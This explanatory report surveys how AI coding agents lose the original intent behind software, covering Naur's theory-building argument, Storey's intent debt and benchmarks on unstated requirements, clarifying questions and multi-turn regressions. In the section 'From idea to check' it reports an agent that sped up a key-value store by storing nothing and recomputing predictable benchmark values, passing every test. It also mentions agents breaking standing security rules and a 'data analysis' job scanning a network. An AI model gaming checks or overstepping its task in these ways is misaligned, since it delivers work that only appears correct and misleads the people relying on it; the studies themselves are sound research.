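# Loss of original intent in AI-generated software and documents: how it happens and how it can be detected

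## What original intent is and where it is kept

The original intent of a piece of software or a document is what the person responsible for it wants it to achieve, including the reasons and constraints that nobody wrote down. When AI systems write and repeatedly revise software or documents, the result can stop serving that intent while still looking correct and passing its checks. The problem is older than AI. Programmers have long had to deal with working code that nobody dares to change because the people who knew its purpose have left. AI systems speed up this loss of intent, and they also take over work in which colleagues used to notice, often unprompted, that something no longer made sense.

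A *specification* is any statement of what the result must do or say, from a sentence in a request to a logical formula. A *test* is a short program that runs the software on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expected. A *coding agent* is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands, with little human input between steps. Its *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in that window. A *diff* is the set of lines that one change adds, removes or alters.

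Suppose a clinic's program texts patients a reminder at midnight, and someone changes the hour from 0 to 10. The one-line diff shows that reminders now go out at ten in the morning, but not why. Perhaps the midnight messages woke people, or perhaps patients call the clinic as soon as they get a reminder, and the front desk opens at ten. Both reasons lead to the same line of code and the same test, but they call for different behavior once the clinic takes on patients in another time zone. The program should follow the patient's clock if the change was meant to avoid waking people, and the clinic's clock if it was meant to match the front desk's hours. An agent that has only the code and the test must guess which clock to use, and the test will pass either way.

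### Heads, records and the result

Most intent is in people's heads. Some is in written records (requests, requirement documents, tests, notes of decisions), and some is in the software or document itself.

Intent is kept in people's heads, but often incompletely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that intent has no authoritative recorded form, because anything written down is already a specification and only approximates it. Asking the owner for the full version does not solve this. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it, and they find out what they want partly by using the result. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent pays out its first four-figure refund.

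Written records hold even less of the intent. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, distinguish the intent a team agrees on from its written form, and argue that the difference rarely caused problems when people built the software. A developer given a short written task knew how the system worked, remembered earlier discussions and could ask colleagues. An agent can ask only the person who prompts it, who in a team is often not the person who knows the answer. In the clinic, the person who knows about the phones works at the front desk and is not part of the conversation. The agent invents answers to any remaining questions or ignores them, and the result still looks complete. This analysis comes from one company's practice, and a controlled experiment is still to come.

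The result also holds some of the intent, mostly in its names and structure. If the clinic's programmer had written a constant called "front desk opening hour" instead of a bare 10, there would have been no question about the time zone. But a name is good evidence of a purpose only if whoever chose it knew the purpose, and a name that a model chose may reflect only the model's guess.

Writers use the phrase *intent gap* differently. Tacheny and colleagues use it for the gap between the team's intent and the written statement. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses it for the gap between informal requirements and the precise behaviour of the program. Here it covers the whole distance between what a person means and what the program or text does.

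### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that records can never hold everything. He held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of it corresponds to in the world and why that part is as it is, and can see how a requested change relates to what is already there.

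His main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language, on a different computer, and started from A's work. B had the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design and the right to ask A for advice. In several major cases, A's members saw at once that B's proposed extensions ignored facilities already in the compiler and relied on patches that destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. The documentation discussed these facilities at length, and A could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible in the code, but many shapeless additions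 had made it useless.

Naur's other case, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, supports the same conclusion. The programmers who installed and repaired the system diagnosed faults from memory and from the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

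Naur argues that better documentation would not have helped. To change a program well, a programmer must see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and nobody can reduce that resemblance to rules, any more than the resemblance between faces, tunes or wines. He therefore considers a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is, he says, "strictly impossible", and he would rather have the new team discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

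The compiler story supports a weaker claim than this. Good documentation failed to get a design across to a motivated group, but the documents did include the facilities that B overlooked, so the story doesn't show that documents can't convey such things. The stronger claim rests on the point about resemblance, which is less convincing now that machines can learn to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anybody stating the criteria. A skill that is hard to reduce to rules therefore isn't necessarily unique to people. But no amount of skill can supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as the clinic's reason for ten o'clock.

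Writers on coding agents disagree about where the theory should now be. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) accepts Naur's premise and concludes that a model has no way to learn the theory, so the programmer must build and carry all of it. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, treats code as a medium in which knowledge persists when no one has it in mind, and which can be run to check its own contents. One example is a program for calculating radiation doses, which contains a constant measured from the treatment machine and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the machine's output changes. This works for facts that a program can measure, but much less well for reasons, since no test that the clinic could run would reveal which of two purposes someone had in mind.

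### Storey's three debts

In Naur's account, a program dies when its team dissolves. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes a team that stayed together and still lost the theory. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), a March paper that later appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue*, adds two kinds of debt to technical debt, the established name for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is in people, and it builds up when the team's shared understanding of the system wears away faster than anyone renews it, until nobody can reason safely about a change. Intent debt is in the gaps in the records. It consists of the goals, constraints and reasons that no document, test or specification contains, so neither a new colleague nor an agent can find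 out what the system is for.

The debts make one another worse. Newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded. People who do not understand a system cannot write down its purpose, and they also make worse decisions in the code, which then becomes harder to understand. Storey expects AI to shift the balance between the debts. Technical debt may well fall because agents can clean up messy code. But a developer who writes code by hand builds at least a partial mental model of it, and one who accepts generated code may not. A team can tidy code years later, but the reason for a decision may be lost permanently if nobody records it at the time.

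Storey's example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course, building a product quickly over one semester. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. In an earlier account on her website, Storey attributed the stall to cognitive debt alone. The March paper adds that the students had also failed to write down their reasons, which makes it a case of intent debt as well. The example illustrates both ideas well, but it is a teacher's anecdote about one team, with no comparison group or measurements, and does not show that the two kinds of debt can be measured separately.

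In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey (2026) responds to a practitioner who asked how a project can have high intent debt if everyone on it knows what they are doing and why. She describes the country crossroads of her Irish childhood, where the locals knew who had right of way and a missing sign did no harm until a driver arrived from out of town. A young company can likewise get by with little on paper because anyone can recover a reason by asking. But a coding agent, like the out-of-town driver, may start every new session without that shared knowledge.

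Other practitioners object that this is ordinary engineering discipline, and that teams will retain the knowledge if they write clear specifications and review thoroughly. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made new structure so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back. Some doubt that past reasons are worth recording, since a team can reconstruct what it needs, and she treats that question as far from settled. She stays close to Naur on one point, writing in June 2026 that even perfect documentation would not build understanding on its own.

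### Misreading, loss, decay and a change of mind

Suppose the clinic discovers that its reminders go out at six in the evening. The agent may have misread the original request when someone asked for "later in the day" and meant the morning, so the program never did what the clinic wanted. Or the program may have been right at first, until an edit made for another purpose changed the hour without anyone deciding to change it. Or the clinic may have changed its mind because patients reply more in the evening, in which case the program does what it should.

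In a fourth case, the program still behaves as the owner wanted, with reminders going out at ten, but the note that explained why has disappeared or gone out of date. The harm comes when someone next changes the program. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of what the owner wanted at each point and who decided what, which can't be recovered from the present code alone.

In this report, *drift* means a divergence between the intent and the current result that nobody with authority over the purpose chose. It includes uncaught misreadings of the intent as well as losses during later work. A decayed record of the intent can lead to drift but is not drift itself. Deliberate changes of mind don't count as drift, however far they take the program from its first version.

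The literature uses *intent drift* for several different failures. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it means that requirements the user has legitimately withdrawn or replaced still influence the answer; *stale requirements* is a better name for these. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) uses the term for the divergence between the intent that a model infers for a change and the diff itself. In security research, *AgenticOS* (2026) uses it for a mismatch between an agent's declared purpose and its actual objective, as when a "data analysis" job scans the network, while *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses it for behaviour that violates a profile of constraints drawn from trusted sources. The term is older than coding agents, and *Predictive Intent Maintenance with Intent Drift Detection in Next Generation Networks* (2024) applies it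 to computer networks that gradually stop meeting their operators' stated goals. Rates of "intent drift" from these papers therefore cannot be compared with each other.

### From idea to check

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, face a general form of the same problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. A model can meet this definition and still fail because nobody gave it a reason it needed. Anyone who delegates work to an AI system has to judge the result against what somebody meant, which can differ from both the result and its tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an agent with the task of speeding up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made it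 six times faster, and no correctness test failed. But the new version stored nothing. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one on request. Nobody had written down that the store must keep its data, and a mathematical proof would not have caught the omission, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In October 2026 OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent, rather than literal obedience to instructions, the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company said that current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

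Intent begins as an idea in someone's head, incomplete and partly unspoken. That person turns it into a request and leaves out whatever seems obvious. An agent turns the request into a result and fills the gaps with guesses. The same agent, other agents or people then revise the result, each working from the current version and whatever record survives. The record may also change shape between them. Tacheny and colleagues describe one person's agent inflating a three-line need into a forty-page document and the next person's agent cutting it down to five bullets, with nobody reading the whole. The result is then checked, usually against tests or a specification that someone derived from the request and that share its omissions. Only the person who had the idea can compare the result with it, and often that person sees the result only once it is in use.

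## Misreading the request at the start

A program has to do something definite with every input it receives, and a request almost never covers all of them. A language model makes the remaining choices as it writes the code. It produces code in small pieces called tokens, each a word, a symbol or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each possible next token from the request and the code so far, and in the simplest set-up it adds the token with the highest score to the program. Where the request leaves a point open, the scores depend mostly on what usually comes next in similar code in the training data. Many current models write a plan first, but they produce it in the same way. The procedure doesn't require a model to list the open choices, and the finished program doesn't show which lines follow from the request and which are guesses.

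*Intent†Coding* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's default overriding a request at a single token. The researchers asked DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, for a function that checks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The model's code correctly checked that the number was even, but then tried candidates starting from 1 instead of 2. The researchers computed the token scores at that point with the request visible and with it masked. Showing the request raised the score of the correct token, "2", from 0.242 to 0.359 and lowered that of "1" from 0.419 to 0.407, so "1" still scored higher. The resulting function wrongly accepts 4, as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. This happened even though the request mentioned even numbers. When a request omits a detail altogether, nothing specific to the user counteracts the default.

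Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates," which remains ambiguous however much weight a model gives it. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], it can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical model writes a one-line function that keeps one copy, since that is what programmers usually want. This is right for somebody cleaning up a mailing list but wrong for somebody checking ticket numbers, where a repeat means that one of the tickets is a forgery and neither should be accepted. The code looks equally good in both cases, and a test on [1,2,3] passes under either reading. The benchmark in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) contains nearly the same request, with an added instruction to preserve the order of the remaining elements, which still leaves both readings open.

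"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous, but even a clear request can lack a requirement that its owner took for granted. Suppose a bank asks for a button that lets support staff reverse a customer's fee. Everyone in the office knows that a supervisor must approve large reversals, so nobody mentions it, and the agent builds a button that reverses any fee immediately. No reading of the request would have produced the approval rule. Sometimes the owner does state every requirement, but the model fails to meet them all in the same program. The owner can then check the program against a list of requirements, which the bank doesn't have.

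### Requirements that nobody stated

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often code passes the test that comes with a request but breaks a requirement that the request left out. For each of 49 problems from HumanEval+, a standard set of small Python exercises, they wrote a complete request, removed some requirements, and turned each removed requirement into a hidden test. The model saw only the shortened request and one visible test, and wrote five solutions. The *intent violation rate* for a problem is the share of solutions passing the visible test that fail at least one hidden test. The overall rate is the average over problems.

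Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. With so few problems, the uncertainty ranges (40 to 68% and 50 to 77%) overlap too much to rank the models. On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet, and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, either all the qualifying solutions broke a hidden requirement or none did. Generating the program again, or comparing several solutions to see where they disagree, would therefore rarely have helped.

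Two of the problems show that whether a solution violates an unstated requirement depends on what ordinary code happens to do. Both require the output to be in ascending order without saying so. The first asks for the unique elements of a list. The list in its visible test, [-2,4,4,6,6], is already in order, so code that keeps the original order passes. (The same test does settle Lahiri's question, because 4 and 6 each appear once in the expected output.) Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. The second problem asks for the prime factors of a number, and every solution met the hidden requirement because the usual way to factorise a number finds the small factors first.

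We can infer little from the rate about everyday requests, because it depends on which requirements the researchers chose to remove. One shortened request asks for a sorted copy of a list. The hidden rule is that the order must be descending if the first and last elements add up to an even number, which no human programmer would guess either. One person also decided what the "intent" of each problem was, so Haing and colleagues present the rate as a relative diagnostic. Still, the bank's approval rule is somewhat like the sorting rule, because it is local and nobody outside the bank could work out the exact threshold. Better models will probably guess more of the conventions that most programs share, but not a rule like this one.

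### Stated requirements that fail together

Writing everything down avoids this problem, but longer lists of requirements are harder to satisfy. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven stated constraints each, such as rounding the output to two decimal places or hiding a password as the user types it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each program met each constraint. *Partial adherence* is the average share of constraints that a program meets, and *strict adherence* is the share of programs that meet all their constraints. According to the abstract, strong models score above 90% on partial adherence and between 39 and 66% on strict adherence. In the results table, however, the six models above 90% partial adherence reach 59 to 84% strict adherence, and the 39% belongs to a weaker model with 82% partial adherence.

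The two measures are more consistent than they seem. If a model meets each of a program's seven constraints with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it meets all seven in about 48% of programs (0.9⁷). To meet all seven in 90% of programs, it would have to meet each constraint 98.5% of the time.

The same calculation for four of the models gives strict rates below the measured ones:

| Model | Partial adherence | Strict, if independent | Strict, measured |
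|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69% | 8% | 18% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 91% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 58% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 79% | 84% |

The most likely reason is that failures cluster in the same programs. A program without input validation breaks both the rule about malformed email addresses and the one about which error code to return, while an easy task may produce no failures. For a given number of failures, clustering leaves more programs with none. The number of constraints also varies between tasks, which has a similar but probably smaller effect. If half the tasks had four constraints and half had ten, the 48% would rise only to 50%.

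Independence can also fail in the other direction, when meeting one constraint makes another harder to meet. In *Intent†Coding*, Fang and colleagues built tasks from up to four simple constraints on a function's output: the type of number, the type of collection, its length and the range of values. DeepSeek-Coder solved 93% of the tasks with two constraints but only 23% of those with four, compared with about 86% expected if the constraints were independent. Part of the fall may come from the length and value constraints being harder, since every four-constraint task includes both. But a failure by CodeLlama, a similar model, shows how constraints can interfere with each other. The task was to return 41 integers, none smaller than a given number *n*. For *n* = 1 the code correctly returned 41 ones. For larger *n* it put *n* in front of its own answer for *n* − 1. With *n* = 3 the result is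 3, 2 and then 41 ones, which is two numbers too many, and only the first is large enough.

Testing requirements one at a time can therefore mislead. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that an output format, an assigned persona and an urgent tone were each harmless or even helpful alone, but combining them could cause large losses in some models. The GPT-4.1 family did not show these losses.

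*Intent†Coding* strengthens the request's influence on each token. It takes the difference between the model's scores with and without the request and adds it to the scores again at several strengths. In the even-number example, adding the full difference once more brings "2" to 0.476 and "1" to 0.395, so the correct token ranks first. On the constraint tasks, the method raised DeepSeek-Coder from 23% to 39% and CodeLlama from 31% to 53%. It requires access to the model's internal scores and can only amplify what the request contains.

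Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested how stated requirements affect agents building whole applications. In each of 80 tasks, an agent built the same web service from scratch, with accounts, articles and comments, using one of eight web frameworks. The simplest version of the task prescribed only the framework. Other versions added up to three requirements: a layered code structure, a particular database, and a particular library for talking to the database. The same 291 checks of the service's behaviour applied to every version. Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the checks in the simplest version. Their pass rates were on average 30 percentage points lower in the fully specified version.

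Every prompt in the experiment contained all of its requirements from the start, and the versions differed in how many there were. The experiment therefore didn't test whether agents forget constraints as they work, although the word "decay" may suggest it. (Losing requirements over many turns is a separate problem.) In failed runs, the agents generally used the prescribed structure and database but built something that didn't work. When the researchers classified 194 failed runs by the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, they found that in 71% the service started and then behaved wrongly, while only 1% were mainly constraint violations.

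The loss also depends on which requirements are prescribed, not only on how many. Prescribing the database PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average, the layered structure by 9, and the access library by less than 2. A service that must use a real database is more work to write, so some of the loss reflects a harder program rather than trouble with combining requirements. GPT-5.2's score even rose from 27 to 48% when the prompt also named the access library, perhaps because that removed a choice, though each figure is based on only four tasks.

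As a separate check, the paper includes 20 feature tasks. The researchers removed features from existing applications and had agents rebuild them to match the conventions in the surrounding code. Only GPT-5.2 completed more than half, and its best result was 55%. These tasks have no unconstrained version for comparison, so they can't be used to check the size of the 30-point loss.

### Asking before building

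Models can resolve ambiguous wording and missing requirements by asking the user, but they often don't ask. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and let models ask about them before writing code. One example is "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The problems lacked 1.6 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Extended reasoning did not help, and Sonnet asked slightly fewer questions with it. Models were better at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places than a missing rule for breaking ties. When a problem lacked three details, they almost never asked about all three.

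*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents working on software and databases. Given every fact they needed, four leading models of early 2026 solved 67 to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When each task was missing three to five facts and the models had to decide whether to ask a simulated colleague, they solved 1 to 39%.

GPT-5.5, a newer model, also asks too few questions. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted it to ask whenever necessary, at a low reasoning setting. It asked only 15% of the questions it needed to, though most of those it did ask were good. Their own method first generates many candidate questions and drops those that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It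 keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably give different outputs. For example, it would keep a question about whether "remove duplicates" should leave one copy, because the outputs differ for [1,2,3,2,4], but drop one about code style, because the outputs would be the same. With this filter, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, and about half of all its questions were needed. The method requires six extra programs per candidate question, and it drops a good question if none of the chosen inputs exposes the difference.

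The benefit of asking questions is clearest on large jobs. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Another model played the client. Without any contact with the client, the inexpensive models GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash delivered fully working software in 6% and 5% of the tasks. They reached 49% and 39% after asking questions, and 75% and 71% when given the complete requirements. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking. Although the researchers explicitly instructed the agents to clarify important details, the agents typically stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements. When the researchers later quizzed the agents about requirements that the client had completely explained, 3 to 6% of the answers were still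 wrong.

The sensible order for an agent appears to be to explore, then ask, then build. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone, so many questions don't arise until the agent has looked around. Li and colleagues got much better results when agents finished asking before they wrote any code, and the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project's files before they asked. When the agents could mix questions with coding, Luna's result fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that agents which ask midway confuse their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, but they compared the two orders in only two models.

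Each question also takes up the user's time, and more questions don't reliably produce better software. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of software faults, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then studied which questions helped to recover it. Results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. Some questions were about things an ordinary user can't know, such as the internal state of a program's cache. The researchers trained a small model to prefer relevant questions that users could answer. Its questions led to as many successful repairs as GPT-5's, with 3.0 questions per report instead of 5.1.

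Which questions are worth asking also depends on the user. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) treats a user's preferences as a finite list of details the user cares about, and accepts any reasonable assumption about the rest. The bank needs to be asked who may approve a reversal, but probably not what colour the button should be. Asking is easier in these experiments than in practice, because the simulated user has the complete requirements and they never change. A real client may not know the answer, or may know it only after seeing the wrong program.

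An agent can also show the user the alternatives. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model to write up to five interpretations of a question and answer each one. Somebody who asked to remove duplicates would see [1,2,3,4] next to [1,3,4] and could pick one without explaining the rule. TiCoder, which asks users to approve or reject candidate tests, also relies on users being able to recognise a right answer. Neither method would help the bank unless the model's guesses included an approval rule.

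## Losing requirements during a long session

Even an owner who answers every question rarely states every requirement at once. Suppose the bank does mention, early in the project, that a supervisor must approve large fee reversals, and the agent builds the check. Over the next few days the bank asks for a new layout, a spreadsheet export and a faster search. By the end of the week, each new feature works, but any member of staff can reverse any fee again, even though nobody at the bank withdrew the rule.

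A model can become less likely to follow a rule even while the rule is still in its context window. As code, error messages and newer requests accumulate, the message containing the rule becomes a smaller share of the text from which the model predicts its next token. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a standing rule and 12 coding tasks. The models broke the rule more often when code comments contained arguments against it, and this tended to increase as the session went on. It happened mostly with rules that conflicted with security or privacy, such as an instruction to write passwords into the code.

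### Designs that emerge over many requests

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured what gets lost when a design arrives piece by piece. In *When the Specification Emerges*, they had agents build the same systems both from a long series of requests and from one complete description. They call the difference SLUMP, a loose acronym for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification".

The systems came from 20 machine-learning papers published at two conferences in 2025. A language model split the papers' methods into 371 components that could be checked separately. The same model then invented a development history for each method, from a vague first idea to the published version, and turned each history into about 60 coding requests. Two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each built every system twice, for a total of 80 runs. The agent received the requests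 one by one and never saw the paper in the gradual condition, while in the control condition it received the whole paper in a single prompt.

A model then inspected each finished program and scored every component on a five-level scale:

- 0: no code attempts the component
- 1: the code attempts it, but the logic is wrong
- 2: the code implements a simplified version
- 3: the code differs in form but does the same job
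- 4: the code closely matches the intended formula and its place in the system

Two people rescored a sample of 120 components and agreed exactly with the model on 92% and 87% of them.

*Mean component faithfulness* (MCF) is the average of these scores. The *dependency integration ratio* (DIR) measures whether the final program uses the parts that the agent built earlier. It is the share of the functions and classes offered by separate modules that the integrated code really calls on. The overall score, IF50, gives each measure half the weight:

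IF50 = ½ × (MCF ÷ 4) + ½ × DIR

The formula adds MCF ÷ 8 and DIR ÷ 2. With gradual requests, Claude Code had an MCF of 2.718 and a DIR of 0.149, for a total of 0.414. With the whole paper, it had 3.031 and 0.303, for a total of 0.530. Of the 0.116 difference, 0.039 comes from the semantic term (MCF) and 0.077 from the structural term (DIR).

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| IF50, gradual requests | 0.414 | 0.479 |
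| IF50, whole paper at once | 0.530 | 0.550 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Semantic part of the gap | 0.039 | less than 0.001 |
| Structural part of the gap | 0.077 | 0.071 |

Codex implemented the components equally well whether it received the whole paper at once or a series of gradual requests, but with gradual requests it reused its own earlier modules about half as much. Claude Code's reuse fell by nearly the same amount, and it also implemented the components less well. Claude Code scored higher with the whole paper on 16 of the 20 papers, and Codex did so on 14.

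One of the papers shows how the two kinds of loss can occur together. It describes a neural network for large biological molecules that keeps three streams of information, one of them coordinates. By turn 40, the requests had specified how the network should update each stream, and the agent (Claude Code or Codex) had written a module that did so. When the agent later consolidated the model, it bypassed this module and left out the coordinate update, losing a requirement it had already understood and met. The component scored 2. When given the whole paper, the same agent kept all three updates and scored 4.

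The seriousness of the structural loss depends on what the owner cares about. A program that ignores its own modules and repeats their logic elsewhere may still do everything the owner wanted, but if someone later corrects a module, the running program won't change. For an owner who cares only about what the program does, the relevant measure is the MCF, on which Codex lost almost nothing. The agents' own tests predicted IF50 poorly.

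Some of the semantic loss may also come from wrong inferences rather than forgetting. Yan and colleagues checked whether an agent could recover each component from the requests. Nearly all were recoverable to some degree, but the requests stated only about two thirds of them outright, whereas the control condition supplied the full paper. The study compares finished programs, so it doesn't show at which turn a requirement disappeared. The development histories are artificial, and each condition was run only once, so the result for any single paper could easily be chance.

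The researchers also built a remedy, ProjectGuard, which keeps two records outside the agent's context window. The first lists the design commitments, the decisions that follow from them and the evidence behind them. It leaves out proposals the user never accepted. The second lists the project's files, functions and classes, taken from the code. Before each request, a model combines the two records with the earlier requests into a short brief that lists the commitments to respect and the modules to reuse. If the context window is too full for the next task, ProjectGuard starts a new session with the brief.

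On Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the MCF from 2.718 to 3.000, which is 90% of the way to the whole-paper result. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and the number scoring 0 or 1 fell from 72 to 49. But the 90% refers only to the semantic part, which is a third of the IF50 gap. The median recovery per paper was also lower, at 35%. On Codex, there was almost no semantic loss to repair, but the median DIR rose by 55% of its earlier level. The experiments don't show whether the records, the briefs or the fresh sessions caused these changes.

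### New code that breaks old behaviour

An agent can have an earlier requirement in its context and still write code that violates it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, using 542 small Python tasks, each extended into an eight-turn conversation. The first turn was a request for a function, and the next seven were requests for input validation, support for numbers written as text, caching (storing results for reuse), a new feature, conversion into a class, logging and finally a faster algorithm. Each follow-up request included an instruction to preserve what was already there.

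After every turn, the researchers ran the original task's tests. The share that passed, called the *regression pass rate*, fell for all six models between the first turn and the last: from 90.2 to 72.4% for GPT-4o, from 87.6 to 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 76.1 to 31.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of tasks ended with a lower rate than they started with. These are old models, and newer ones would probably lose less on such short functions.

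For five of the six models, the largest drop came when the user asked for validation or for more kinds of input. Suppose a function accepts any number, and the user asks it to reject invalid input. A model that adds a check allowing only whole numbers has followed the latest request, but the function now rejects 2.5, which it handled correctly before. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures and found that this kind of "over-guarding" was the most common, at 29%. Over-guarding and other conflicts between new and old code together made up 56%. Requirements the model dropped or only partly kept made up 21%, and code that had grown too complex or lost necessary parts made up 11%. The rest were mistakes from the first turn.

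Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. *Snowball Recap* puts a list of all earlier requests in front of each new one. *Verification Gate* runs the tests after each turn and compares the pass rate with the previous turn's. If the rate has dropped, the model gets one more try, using the last version that passed, the number of failed tests and the current request.

| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3, final pass rate | Fall since first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, final pass rate | Fall since first turn |
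|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 11.8 points | 31.6% | 44.5 points |
| Recap | 80.1% | 11.1 points | 35.8% | 40.3 points |
| Gate | 87.9% | 3.2 points | 47.3% | 28.8 points |
| Both | 87.0% | 3.5 points | 42.3% | 33.8 points |

For DeepSeek-V3, the drop in the rate is more informative than the final rate, because the runs with a remedy happened to start about three points higher, before either remedy had taken effect. Judged by the drop, the recap hardly helped the model.

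The remedies address different failures. A recap helps when a model has lost track of a requirement. But when a new check makes the function reject 2.5, the model may have kept track of the requirement to accept all numbers but failed to detect that the check violates it. Running the function on 2.5 exposes the mistake. The gate protects only behaviour that a test covers. If the bank's approval rule has no test, a version without the rule passes the gate, while a recap would at least have restated the rule to the model.

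The tests cover only what the first turn asked for, so a model that dropped the caching or the logging at turn eight would not lose a point. Forgotten requirements are probably more common than the 21% suggests. The comparison also favors the gate over the recap, because the gate accepts or rejects code using the same tests later used to score it.

### Withdrawn requirements that stay active

Long conversations can also retain outdated requirements. If the bank first sets the approval threshold at $100 and later raises it to $250, both figures are in the conversation, and the agent has to work out which one applies. Zhang and colleagues built IntentFlux, a benchmark for studying stale requirements, by turning ordinary tasks with known answers into such conversations. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, but the final set always matches the original task, so the original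 grading still applies. The user gives a plausible but wrong value for some requirements and later corrects it. The user also adds plausible extra requirements and later drops them. The researchers kept only the extras that would change the grade if the agent followed them.

Across 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.476 in the easiest conversations to 0.384 in the hardest. The easiest conversations averaged about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn requirements, compared with 2.2 and 2.5 in the hardest. Newer and larger models also did worse in harder conversations. On a smaller set of 125 tasks, eight models fully solved 58 to 64% when given the final task in a single message, but only 18 to 26% after the hardest conversations.

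The harder conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns instead of 13. To test whether length alone explained the loss, the researchers stated the whole task in the first message and filled the remaining turns with confirmations that nothing had changed. The score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while conversations of the same length with real changes scored 0.469. Length therefore accounts for little of the loss. But the user in this control neither changed any requirements nor spread them over several messages, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from outdated requirements and how much from scattered ones.

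Summarising the history didn't reliably help. On conversations of medium difficulty, the model Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 with the full history, and 0.354 and 0.392 with two summarising systems. A summary can keep both the $100 and the $250. It can also drop the old figure but keep a conclusion that the agent drew from it, such as a plan to route most reversals to a supervisor.

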